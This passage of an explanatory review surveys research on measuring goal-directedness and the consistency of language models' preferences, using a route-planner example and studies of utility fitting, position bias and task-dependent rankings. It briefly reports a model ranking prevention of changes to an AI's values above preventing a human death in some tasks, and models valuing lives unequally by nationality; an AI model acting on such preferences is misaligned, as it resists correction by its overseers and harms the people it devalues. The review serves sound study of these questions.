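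A thermostat isn't an agent either, because it would go on switching the heater on in a cold room even if the heater had started cooling the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stay fixed after training. The stored list is like the thermostat because it sends drivers down B whatever the toll, though an engineer who expected a lower toll might have stored a different list.

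This definition also distinguishes the phone from the self-driving car. Suppose drivers grow suspicious of the phone and take A whenever it displays B. The phone will still display B, because its program contains nothing about how drivers respond. But if the car's steering starts pulling left, the car will steer right to stay on B.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a record of behaviour. A *device* maps what it has seen to an output. An *agent* picks the outputs that best serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each explanation is a weighted mixture of many specific hypotheses and gives the record some probability, which we can call M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

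P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The method quantifies Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances. Orseau and colleagues tested it on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move could depend on the last move and on what was in front of the triangle, while under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. It still strongly favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36. Running in circles and following the walls were both evidence for a device, and after 100 random moves the probability of a device was 0.92.

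In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation did better than any explanation that treated the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal, but much worse than one that treated it as an agent that occasionally changes goals. The conclusion therefore depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered.

To apply the method to the route planner, suppose all three roads are open for ten mornings, the toll is 5, and the planner takes B each time. A device with unknown habits has a 1 in 3 chance of taking B on the first morning, 2 in 4 on the second, 3 in 5 on the third and so on, so its chance of taking B all ten times is 1 in 66. An agent might have one of three equally likely goals: minimising minutes plus twice the toll, minimising time, or seeing the river from C. With the first goal and an unknown error rate, its chances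 of taking B are 1 in 2, 2 in 3 and so on, or 1 in 11 overall. The other two goals contribute little, so M_g is about a third of this, or 1 in 33. The probability that the planner is an agent is two thirds, and the probability for the stored list is the same.

We now add ten mornings with a toll of 3 and let the device's habits depend on the toll. The planner with the formula switches to A, and its probability of being an agent rises to 98.6%. The planner with the stored list keeps taking B, and its probability falls to about 0.01%. But if we add a fourth goal, enjoying the view from B, both planners have a 98.1% probability of being agents.

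We could also add to the list a device that computes minutes plus twice the toll and picks the plan with the lowest total. It would predict the first planner's choices perfectly, so the result would depend mostly on how likely we thought that device was to begin with. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, say that a thermostat is a similarly close case, because "keep the room near the set temperature" is about as simple as "heat when it is cold". By contrast, AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without any search, and saying that it wants to win is far simpler than listing its weights.

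Kenton and colleagues object that the method is of little use when a system has very few possible behaviours, and that it uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. Both problems occur in the ten mornings with a constant toll. Changing the toll largely solved them, but required an experiment.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance we can predict a system by assuming that it optimises a particular utility function U. They don't assume that it optimises perfectly. For each level of success a system might have, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible. In a single decision, these policies have the form

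π_β(d | s) = e^(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ e^(β·E[U | d′, s])

Here s is the situation, d is an action, and β is how sharply the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the advantage of the best-predicting β over random guessing among n actions:

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best fit is β = log 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always goes right scores 0, because knowing where the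 cheese is doesn't help predict its moves.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because its behaviour is no more likely to be an accident than always running towards the cheese. They note that one could attach a minus sign to such scores to show that the behaviour lowers U. This would not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's point that a system could be bad at pursuing the opposite goal.

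MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and found that goal-directedness scores fell towards zero as they made a policy more random. The score for optimal policies fell when they enlarged the target area, which makes sense because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the program searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high even with a larger target area, because the policies headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to have a narrower goal than the real one.

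For the route planner, let U = −(minutes + 2 × toll), with tolls of 5 and 3 equally common. The planner with the formula always takes the best of the three roads, so it scores log 3, or about 1.10. The stored list scores 0.30. Its score is above zero because it never takes C, the worst road at either toll.

### Using the abilities a model has

A system may do badly at a task because it isn't aiming at the outcome or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

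GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The researchers estimate a model's abilities from subtasks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can, using noisy measurements that it can repeat freely. The researchers first ask it only to find the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's average 16.8 cm and the model's own average 16.2 cm. The model's score is its gain over random towers divided by the simulated builder's gain, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67.

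The other three tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height:

- In the *cognitive effort* task, the model knows the heights and only has to state the best division.
- In the *plan and execute* task, it also has to build the towers, while the program sometimes changes its actions or inserts irrelevant text.
- In the *combined* task, it has to measure the blocks as well.

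Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even on the two tasks that involved measuring, they seemed to fall only slightly short of 1. Several models reached 1 on cognitive effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when that was the whole task, but no better than the others at plan and execute, so they scored lower on that task. The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks.

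The models typically failed by measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Long conversations don't fully explain the decline, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

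Developers have since released much more capable models, so the ranking is dated. The gap between the models' abilities and how fully they used them is more interesting, because the models may have been pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught them to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model could therefore score low on the goal in the prompt while strongly pursuing a different one.

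The route planner shows a limitation of this measure, because the planner with the formula and the stored list both score 1. The planner with the formula uses all its ability. The stored list does too, since it can't add up minutes and tolls, and always choosing B does as well as any other fixed choice when the two tolls are equally common. GD measures how fully a system uses its abilities to reach a goal, on the assumption that somebody has given it that goal.

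The table compares the three measures for drivers' actual journeys, with all roads open and the two tolls equally common. The first row uses the twenty mornings and the three original goals.

| Measure | Formula, drivers follow it | Stored list, drivers follow it | Formula, nobody follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an agent | 98.6% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| MEG | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| GD | 1 | 1 | undefined (0/0) |

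If nobody follows the phone, every display is equally good for drivers' journeys, so we can't predict which road it will show from any goal about those journeys. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a utility function it can't affect. But if even one driver in a hundred follows the phone, and the rest choose as they would have anyway, all three measures give it the same score as if everyone did, because B is still the best road to display at a toll of 5, however small the effect. The phone and the car therefore get the same scores, although the phone's program has no information about whether anyone is driving.

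### Adding a look inside

Behaviour that looks aimless may be sensible given what a system believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity. The researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to mazes. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

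The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths, it picked up a key lying on one of them 67.3% of the time. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The tendency to go for the key didn't come from the instruction, so it could be a preference of the model's own. It could also be a mistake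 about what the task requires, and these results don't distinguish the two.

The probes predicted the layout of the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. After the model had reasoned, the maps were less accurate, but accuracy in predicting its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Using the model's activity before reasoning, a probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses.

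The researchers then checked the model's moves against the recovered maps and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal on those maps, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. The researchers conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the 57.9% figure needs a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually bring the model closer to the goal, so even a random wrong move would often be optimal on an inaccurate map. The real grid also accounted for the model's moves better than the recovered maps did.

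It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. When the researchers edited its activity one layer at a time at the positions they had probed, its moves didn't change. Edits had an effect only when they covered every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. The evidence that the representations cause the behaviour is therefore weaker than in the Othello experiments.

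Even with perfect records of a system's past behaviour, an observer cannot always predict its future behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent is guided by an internal model of the world and derive bounds on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in new environments. MacDermott and colleagues likewise warn that a utility function may predict a system's behaviour well in one setting and badly in another.

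### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. They begin with goals that the agent cannot influence. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every move is optimal. They conclude that under the behavioural definition, unless it is qualified, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

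MEG handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. When every move is equally good, the prediction is the same as random guessing, so the score is 0 however one draws the diagram. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available in such a grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score only as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness. An experimenter could get more evidence by adding cheese to the grid, so that some moves are better than others.

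Deciding how specifically to describe a goal is a harder problem. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal may be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always add another detail to the description, and they see no general way to decide which description is right. Experiments can rule out some descriptions, for example by replacing the cheese with olives, but there will always be others that nobody has tested.

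Which of the two planners seems more goal-directed depends on the outcome we measure. When utility depends on minutes and tolls, the planner with the formula has a MEG of 1.10 and the stored list 0.30. When utility depends only on which road drivers take, the stored list scores 1.10, because it always picks B, and the planner with the formula scores 0.41, because it takes each road half the time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Any system that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score for "producing its own actions", so they advise against scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

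Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these methods treat a system as the only agent in its world. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that heads the wrong way may be bluffing. Methods from game theory can model this, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Kenton and colleagues' framework does allow several agents, so the objection is mainly about the amount of computation. The objection is still serious for route planners, because two popular navigation apps change the traffic that each has to predict.

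They also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it. But Arghal and colleagues probed a single model's activity while it worked on a task, which is much easier than comparing the raw weights of many networks.

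Orseau and colleagues partly agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, since they call their own definition relative and their probabilities subjective. But once two observers have agreed on the possible goals, the rival explanations and the prior, they will calculate the same probability from the same record. Whether the stored list responds to the toll doesn't depend on the observer, but the observer's choices matter when we go from "it switches roads when the toll changes" to "it aims at quick, cheap journeys". Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

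One proposed alternative is to put AI agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without first deciding what goals the agents have. It is hard to see how this avoids the problem of grain. An agent that keeps trying to book a cancelled train to Leeds is persistent if we count attempts to book that train, but if we count attempts to reach Leeds, the persistent agent is the one that gives up on the train and books a coach.

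## How consistent the choices of language models are

Most experiments on language models' preferences check only whether a ranking or a utility function fits the models' choices, and don't examine goals. Some researchers have found almost perfect consistency, while others have concluded that no single utility function fits. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked the models to compare and in what setting.

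### Budgets and prices

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on sets of 25 budget problems. In each problem, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. Each set used one of four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the model and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set 100 times.

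Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP, depending on the version, and the critical cost efficiency index averaged at least 0.997. People who faced the same problems averaged between 0.963 and 0.985 on the index. Luck doesn't explain the result, because 99.9% of simulated shoppers who divided their points at random violated GARP.

The scores fell when the researchers described the same budgets differently. At first, they told the model how many units one point would buy. When they instead told it how many points one unit cost, the average index dropped to between 0.70 and 0.90. Offering 11 ready-made bundles instead of a free choice lowered it to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores fell too, but by less. With the new price wording, the model hardly responded to prices when choosing between risky assets or between payment dates.

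Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the format is unfamiliar. But a shopper who always splits the points evenly satisfies GARP, so this habit would lower the score only if the model followed it on some problems but not others. A shopper with a fixed ranking of bundles would make the same choices however the prices were worded. The high scores therefore measure how GPT-3.5 answered one kind of question.

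### A utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between possible outcomes rather than budgets. They showed each model two "observations about the state of the world" at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking Earth. These make 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the pairs whose ranking was most uncertain. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they showed each pair in both orders.

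They then fitted a version of Thurstone's random utility model. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of random variation σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%.

More capable models were more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or put the questions after unrelated software logs. The researchers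 conclude that language models develop value systems.

However, the outcomes on the list were so varied that cycles were unlikely. The noisy route planner produces a cycle 17% of the time because its three values are close together. If the gaps were ten times as wide, it would produce one less than once in 100,000 trials. Most people with only a rough idea of what they wanted would still rank a fall in poverty above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid. A low rate of cycles on such a list shows that a model ranks outcomes in a broad order, but it is weaker evidence that the model can rank similar outcomes consistently.

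A common objection is that a forced answer need not reflect a preference. Someone who has to say whether a stranger in Lima or one in Lagos should recover from an illness may reject the question and pick one just to get past it. Mazeika and colleagues reply that a random utility model can represent this as indifference, with each answer given half the time. Arbitrary answers would also be hard to predict, but the fitted utilities predict held-out answers well.

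This is a good reply to the claim that the answers are random, but it doesn't show that they come from a preference. A model that estimated what a typical person would say could be just as predictable. Given its wording, the question could also be about which event would be better news. An unexpected gift of $30 is much more surprising news than a patient's recovery somewhere. A model could rank pieces of news consistently without that ranking showing which event it would bring about if it could choose only one.

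### What averaging over order does to position bias

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its label or its place in the list. When GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it usually answered "A" whichever outcome was labeled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, so a model that always answers "A" gets 50% for each outcome, which they interpret as indifference. To support this interpretation, they show that averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

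Suppose a model values x above y by 1 on the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, but adds 3 to whichever option is labelled A. It chooses x 98% of the time when x is A and 12% of the time when x is B, an average of 55%. Without the bias, it would choose x 73% of the time. Averaging stops the bias from favouring either option, but it also makes the preference look weaker than it is. If the bonus for A were 10, the model would answer "A" almost every time, and the average would be 50%. An observer would then call the model indifferent, although it still values x above y by 1.

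Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids this problem. In the example, the log odds of choosing x are 4 when x is A and −2 when x is B, and their average is 1, the true difference. But a researcher can't estimate the odds precisely enough from ten answers that are all "A", and needs far more answers or access to the scores inside the model.

### Six tests on investment portfolios

Buchanan and Foster used the scores, called *logits*, that a language model gives every possible next word or symbol. The usual rule for sampling an answer from these scores is the same logit formula that economists use for choice. When a model must answer with a single letter, the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" shows how strongly it favours one option. For models whose logits they couldn't see, they estimated the difference from repeated answers.

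The study tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, on choices between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. It showed each menu in more than one order to correct for position bias, except in the reflexivity test. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores. A score of 1 means a model fully satisfies the condition.

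| Condition | What satisfies it | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with a label from the menu | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Between a worse and a better portfolio lies one that the model values equally with a reference portfolio | 1.000 | 1.000 |
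| Transitivity | Choices from three pairs fit one order | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models did well on the conditions about return and risk, and badly on the two about irrelevant features of the menu. Buchanan and Foster argue that failing reflexivity does the investor no harm, since the portfolio is the same either way. That is true when the portfolios are identical, but the same bias could determine which of two slightly different portfolios a model chooses.

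The independence condition is stricter than WARP because it concerns odds. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. If a model favoured one portfolio by 1,000 to 1, such a change could reduce its chance of choosing that portfolio only from 99.9% to 98.5%. If it favoured the portfolio by 3 to 2, the chance could fall from 60% to 9%. The researchers conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability shows only when the options are nearly tied.

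Consistency was easy under these conditions because two numbers described everything relevant about a portfolio, so a model could pass the tests on return and risk by applying a simple formula. All twelve models avoided risk, some almost four times as strongly as others. The researchers also trained a version of Llama 3.1 to show a risk attitude they had chosen, and its choices then closely matched the target. A model's consistent attitude to risk can therefore be the result of deliberate training.

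### Judgments in dollars

Choosing the better of two options is easier than saying how much better it is. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, flats and hotel rooms. In some questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for one item. In others, they named two items with their prices and asked how much one price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

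A model's estimates of what each option is worth to a user should agree with its answer when asked to compare the options directly. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $150 for room X, which costs $120, and up to $200 for room Y, which costs $150. The user would gain $30 from X and $50 from Y, so the price of Y could rise by $20 before the user stopped caring which room to book. If the model is asked directly for that price increase and answers −$10, a program using the estimates for each room will book Y, while a program using the direct answer will book X.

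The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered 300 questions 15 times. For each of nine combinations of item type and user description, the researchers looked for the item values that best fitted the average answers, with no limits on what those values could be. Five models failed this test in all nine combinations, and Qwen failed in four. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed price for flights and flats, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels.

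Direct comparisons of two offers disagreed with the difference between the two maximum prices in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. The two methods clearly favored opposite choices in 2% to 12.5% of cases. Adding up several small steps between two offers also often gave a different answer from comparing the offers directly.

Qwen failed least often but had the largest average error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more between attempts, which makes a lasting inconsistency harder to detect with only 15 answers per question. A low failure rate on such a test can therefore result from noisy answers.

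The test assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the user whatever they buy. People may care more about a dollar after paying a high rent, so a perfectly consistent person could fail the test. This assumption doesn't explain the results well, because the relative errors were smallest for flats, where the sums were largest. People's stated prices are also known to depend on wording. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

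### Changing the task around the choice

In most of these experiments, the model answers a question with no surrounding task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices inside writing tasks. In four versions, the model had to choose between two options to complete a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth version gave no task. The five models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, could reason briefly before answering.

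In one experiment, language models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, differences were statistically significant in 37% of comparisons between tasks, 10% of comparisons between wordings of the question, and 5% of comparisons between levels of randomness in sampling. The stability under rewording that Mazeika's group had relied on is therefore weak evidence that a model's choices stay stable when the task changes.

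The overall order of 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering* was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two tasks. But on average across the models, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. The changes were smallest for world events such as nuclear war, and larger for human lives, animals and the model's own survival. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

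Exchange rates were less stable than rankings. *Utility Engineering* reported, based on fitted utilities, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utilities of pairs of outcomes, and found that for a typical pair the largest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two tasks picked at random, the ratios typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Such ratios also depend on which outcome counts as zero, here "no change", and can become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

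The results complicate the claim that larger models are more coherent. Statistically significant changes in rank were most common in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 33%, and least common in the small Llama 3.1 8B, at 12%. The average change was about the same, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama, but Claude's answers were probably less noisy, which made a shift of the same size easier to detect. Claude's exchange rates did change more, typically by a factor of 3.68, compared with 1.69 for Llama.

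A model that ranks options differently in different tasks isn't necessarily making a mistake. An editor may rank stories differently for a newspaper and for a school magazine. If the task matters to the chooser, it belongs in the description of the option, as with Sen's dinner guest. The model may also be guessing what the person who asked for a Reddit post wants the post to say. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's own preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects. Either way, a ranking measured in one task may not hold in another.

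### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, kept the task fixed and still found that one ranking often wasn't enough to predict a model's choices. They gave seven open-weight models every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the labels.

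If a model's choices come from one ranking with the same kind of noise on every option, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, then it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. For nearly every model and list, the choices broke this rule more than chance would explain. This was true even within a single wording and order, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

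This doesn't refute the model that Mazeika's group fitted, because that model allows some options to be noisier than others. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for X and 0.3 for the others. Then X beats Y 53% of the time and Y beats Z 99% of the time, but X beats Z only 65% of the time. A true cycle would be stronger evidence against the model, and Chawla and colleagues show one. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. But among 19,600 triples, a single cycle could be due to chance.

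One proposal is that a model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose a planner uses the orders B-A-C, A-C-B and C-B-A equally often. It then chooses B over A, A over C and C over B two thirds of the time each, which is the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet found in majority voting. Rates of 70% for all three choices would disprove the proposal, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three, so the rates from a mixture of rankings can't average more than two thirds.

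Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler showed that enough rankings can explain any choice function, so the important test is prediction. The researchers fitted up to five rankings with some pairs left out, then used the rankings to predict the choices in those pairs. Several rankings predicted at least as well as one in most cases, and helped most with the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the moral dilemmas, which is close to the limit the researchers set. In simulations, their method was less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer.

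Extra rankings don't have to represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 also needed about three rankings for the sizes of cities. Denver came third in two of them, nearly level with New York, and 41st in the most common one. The model seems to have conflicting information about Denver's population, and something similar could explain some of its moral choices.

### Why the results differ

A model can choose transitively between pairs and still be badly inconsistent about how much more one option is worth than another. Suppose it rates B as worth 2 minutes more than A, A as worth 5 more than C, and B as worth 10 more than C. The ranking is transitive, but no utility scale fits these amounts, because the first two imply that B is worth 7 more than C. The failures that Ford's group found are therefore compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, but they are a reason to distrust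 exchange rates, which depend on amounts. They also concern what a described user wants, and a model could be poor at estimating a stranger's preferences while being consistent about its own.

*Utility Engineering* and the work on several rankings disagree partly about the options. Fifty people in front of a car are harder to rank than items on a list that runs from kayaks to asteroids. They also disagree partly about the standard of proof. With enough repeated answers, a researcher can detect departures from a single ranking that are too small to matter. Gemma 4 31B broke the rule for a single noisy ranking on every list, but on three of the four lists a second ranking added nothing.

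| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive choices between pairs | Widely different outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues); portfolios, with few exceptions (Buchanan and Foster) | To some extent, jokes, moral dilemmas and difficult facts (Chawla and colleagues) |
| GARP | Two goods with a familiar price wording (Chen and colleagues) | The same budgets with another wording, or as lists of bundles |
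| Same choice in either order | Pairs with a clear favourite | Identical or nearly tied options |
| Consistent amounts | Flights and flats, approximately (Ford and colleagues) | Hotels |
| Same ranking in every task | The broad order of very different outcomes (Trhlik and colleagues) | Similar outcomes, and exchange rates |

These experiments provide little evidence about alpha and WARP on ordinary menus, because almost all of them use pairs, and choices between pairs can't reveal a rule like picking the second-quickest plan. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio, but it was always clearly worse than the other two. A stronger test would give a model three or four closely matched options, remove them one at a time, and check whether its choices still fit the ranking implied by its choices between pairs.

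## Whether the preferences language models reveal guide what they do elsewhere

Someone who prefers tea to coffee will usually order tea in a café and walk a little further for it when the nearest shop has run out. If she chose tea in every questionnaire but did neither, we would doubt that the questionnaires measured a preference. Researchers can test language models in the same way. If a ranking fitted to a model's forced choices reflects a disposition that explains its behaviour, the ranking should help predict what the model does when nobody asks it to compare two options. We can call this *carry-over*.

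### Offering a model what it ranks highly

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, would do better work for a reward they ranked highly. They first repeated the procedure Mazeika's group had used, with four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting political policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. The rankings also almost always placed saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

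The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

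More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, the entry written for the higher-ranked reward won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the higher-ranked reward.

Other changes to the prompt had clear effects:

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
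| High-ranked reward | Low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| High-ranked reward | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Appeal for effort | No appeal, same reward | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the reward | Competition with no reward | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort, which stressed how much the competition mattered, reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while a higher-ranked reward made them less than two words longer.

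### What the missing effect rules out

Zhou and Ackerman checked several ordinary explanations. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the rewards' utilities, as it should have if the rewards had been too similar. The appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they had not already been doing their best. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference. The experiment was also large enough to detect a moderate effect. An effect half as large as that of the words "world-class" would have given a win rate of about 55.6%, which is above the confidence interval.

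The models may also not have believed the offer, which is harder to rule out. A reward can motivate someone only if they think better work will help bring it about, and an essay competition that saves a thousand lives is not very believable. In a LessWrong discussion of the experiment, one commenter concedes that it is hard to tell an AI realistically that lives depend on its essay. But disbelief doesn't easily explain why harmful causes made the work worse, since they appeared in the same kind of sentence. Still, a model that thinks both kinds of cause are probably fictional might avoid helping the harmful ones without making an extra effort for the good ones.

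The models may also work equally well whoever benefits. A conscientious translator may like one client much more than another, and invite only that client to dinner, but still translate equally well for both. Developers train language models to be helpful to everyone, so a model with real preferences about who lives and who dies might produce the same result as a model with none.

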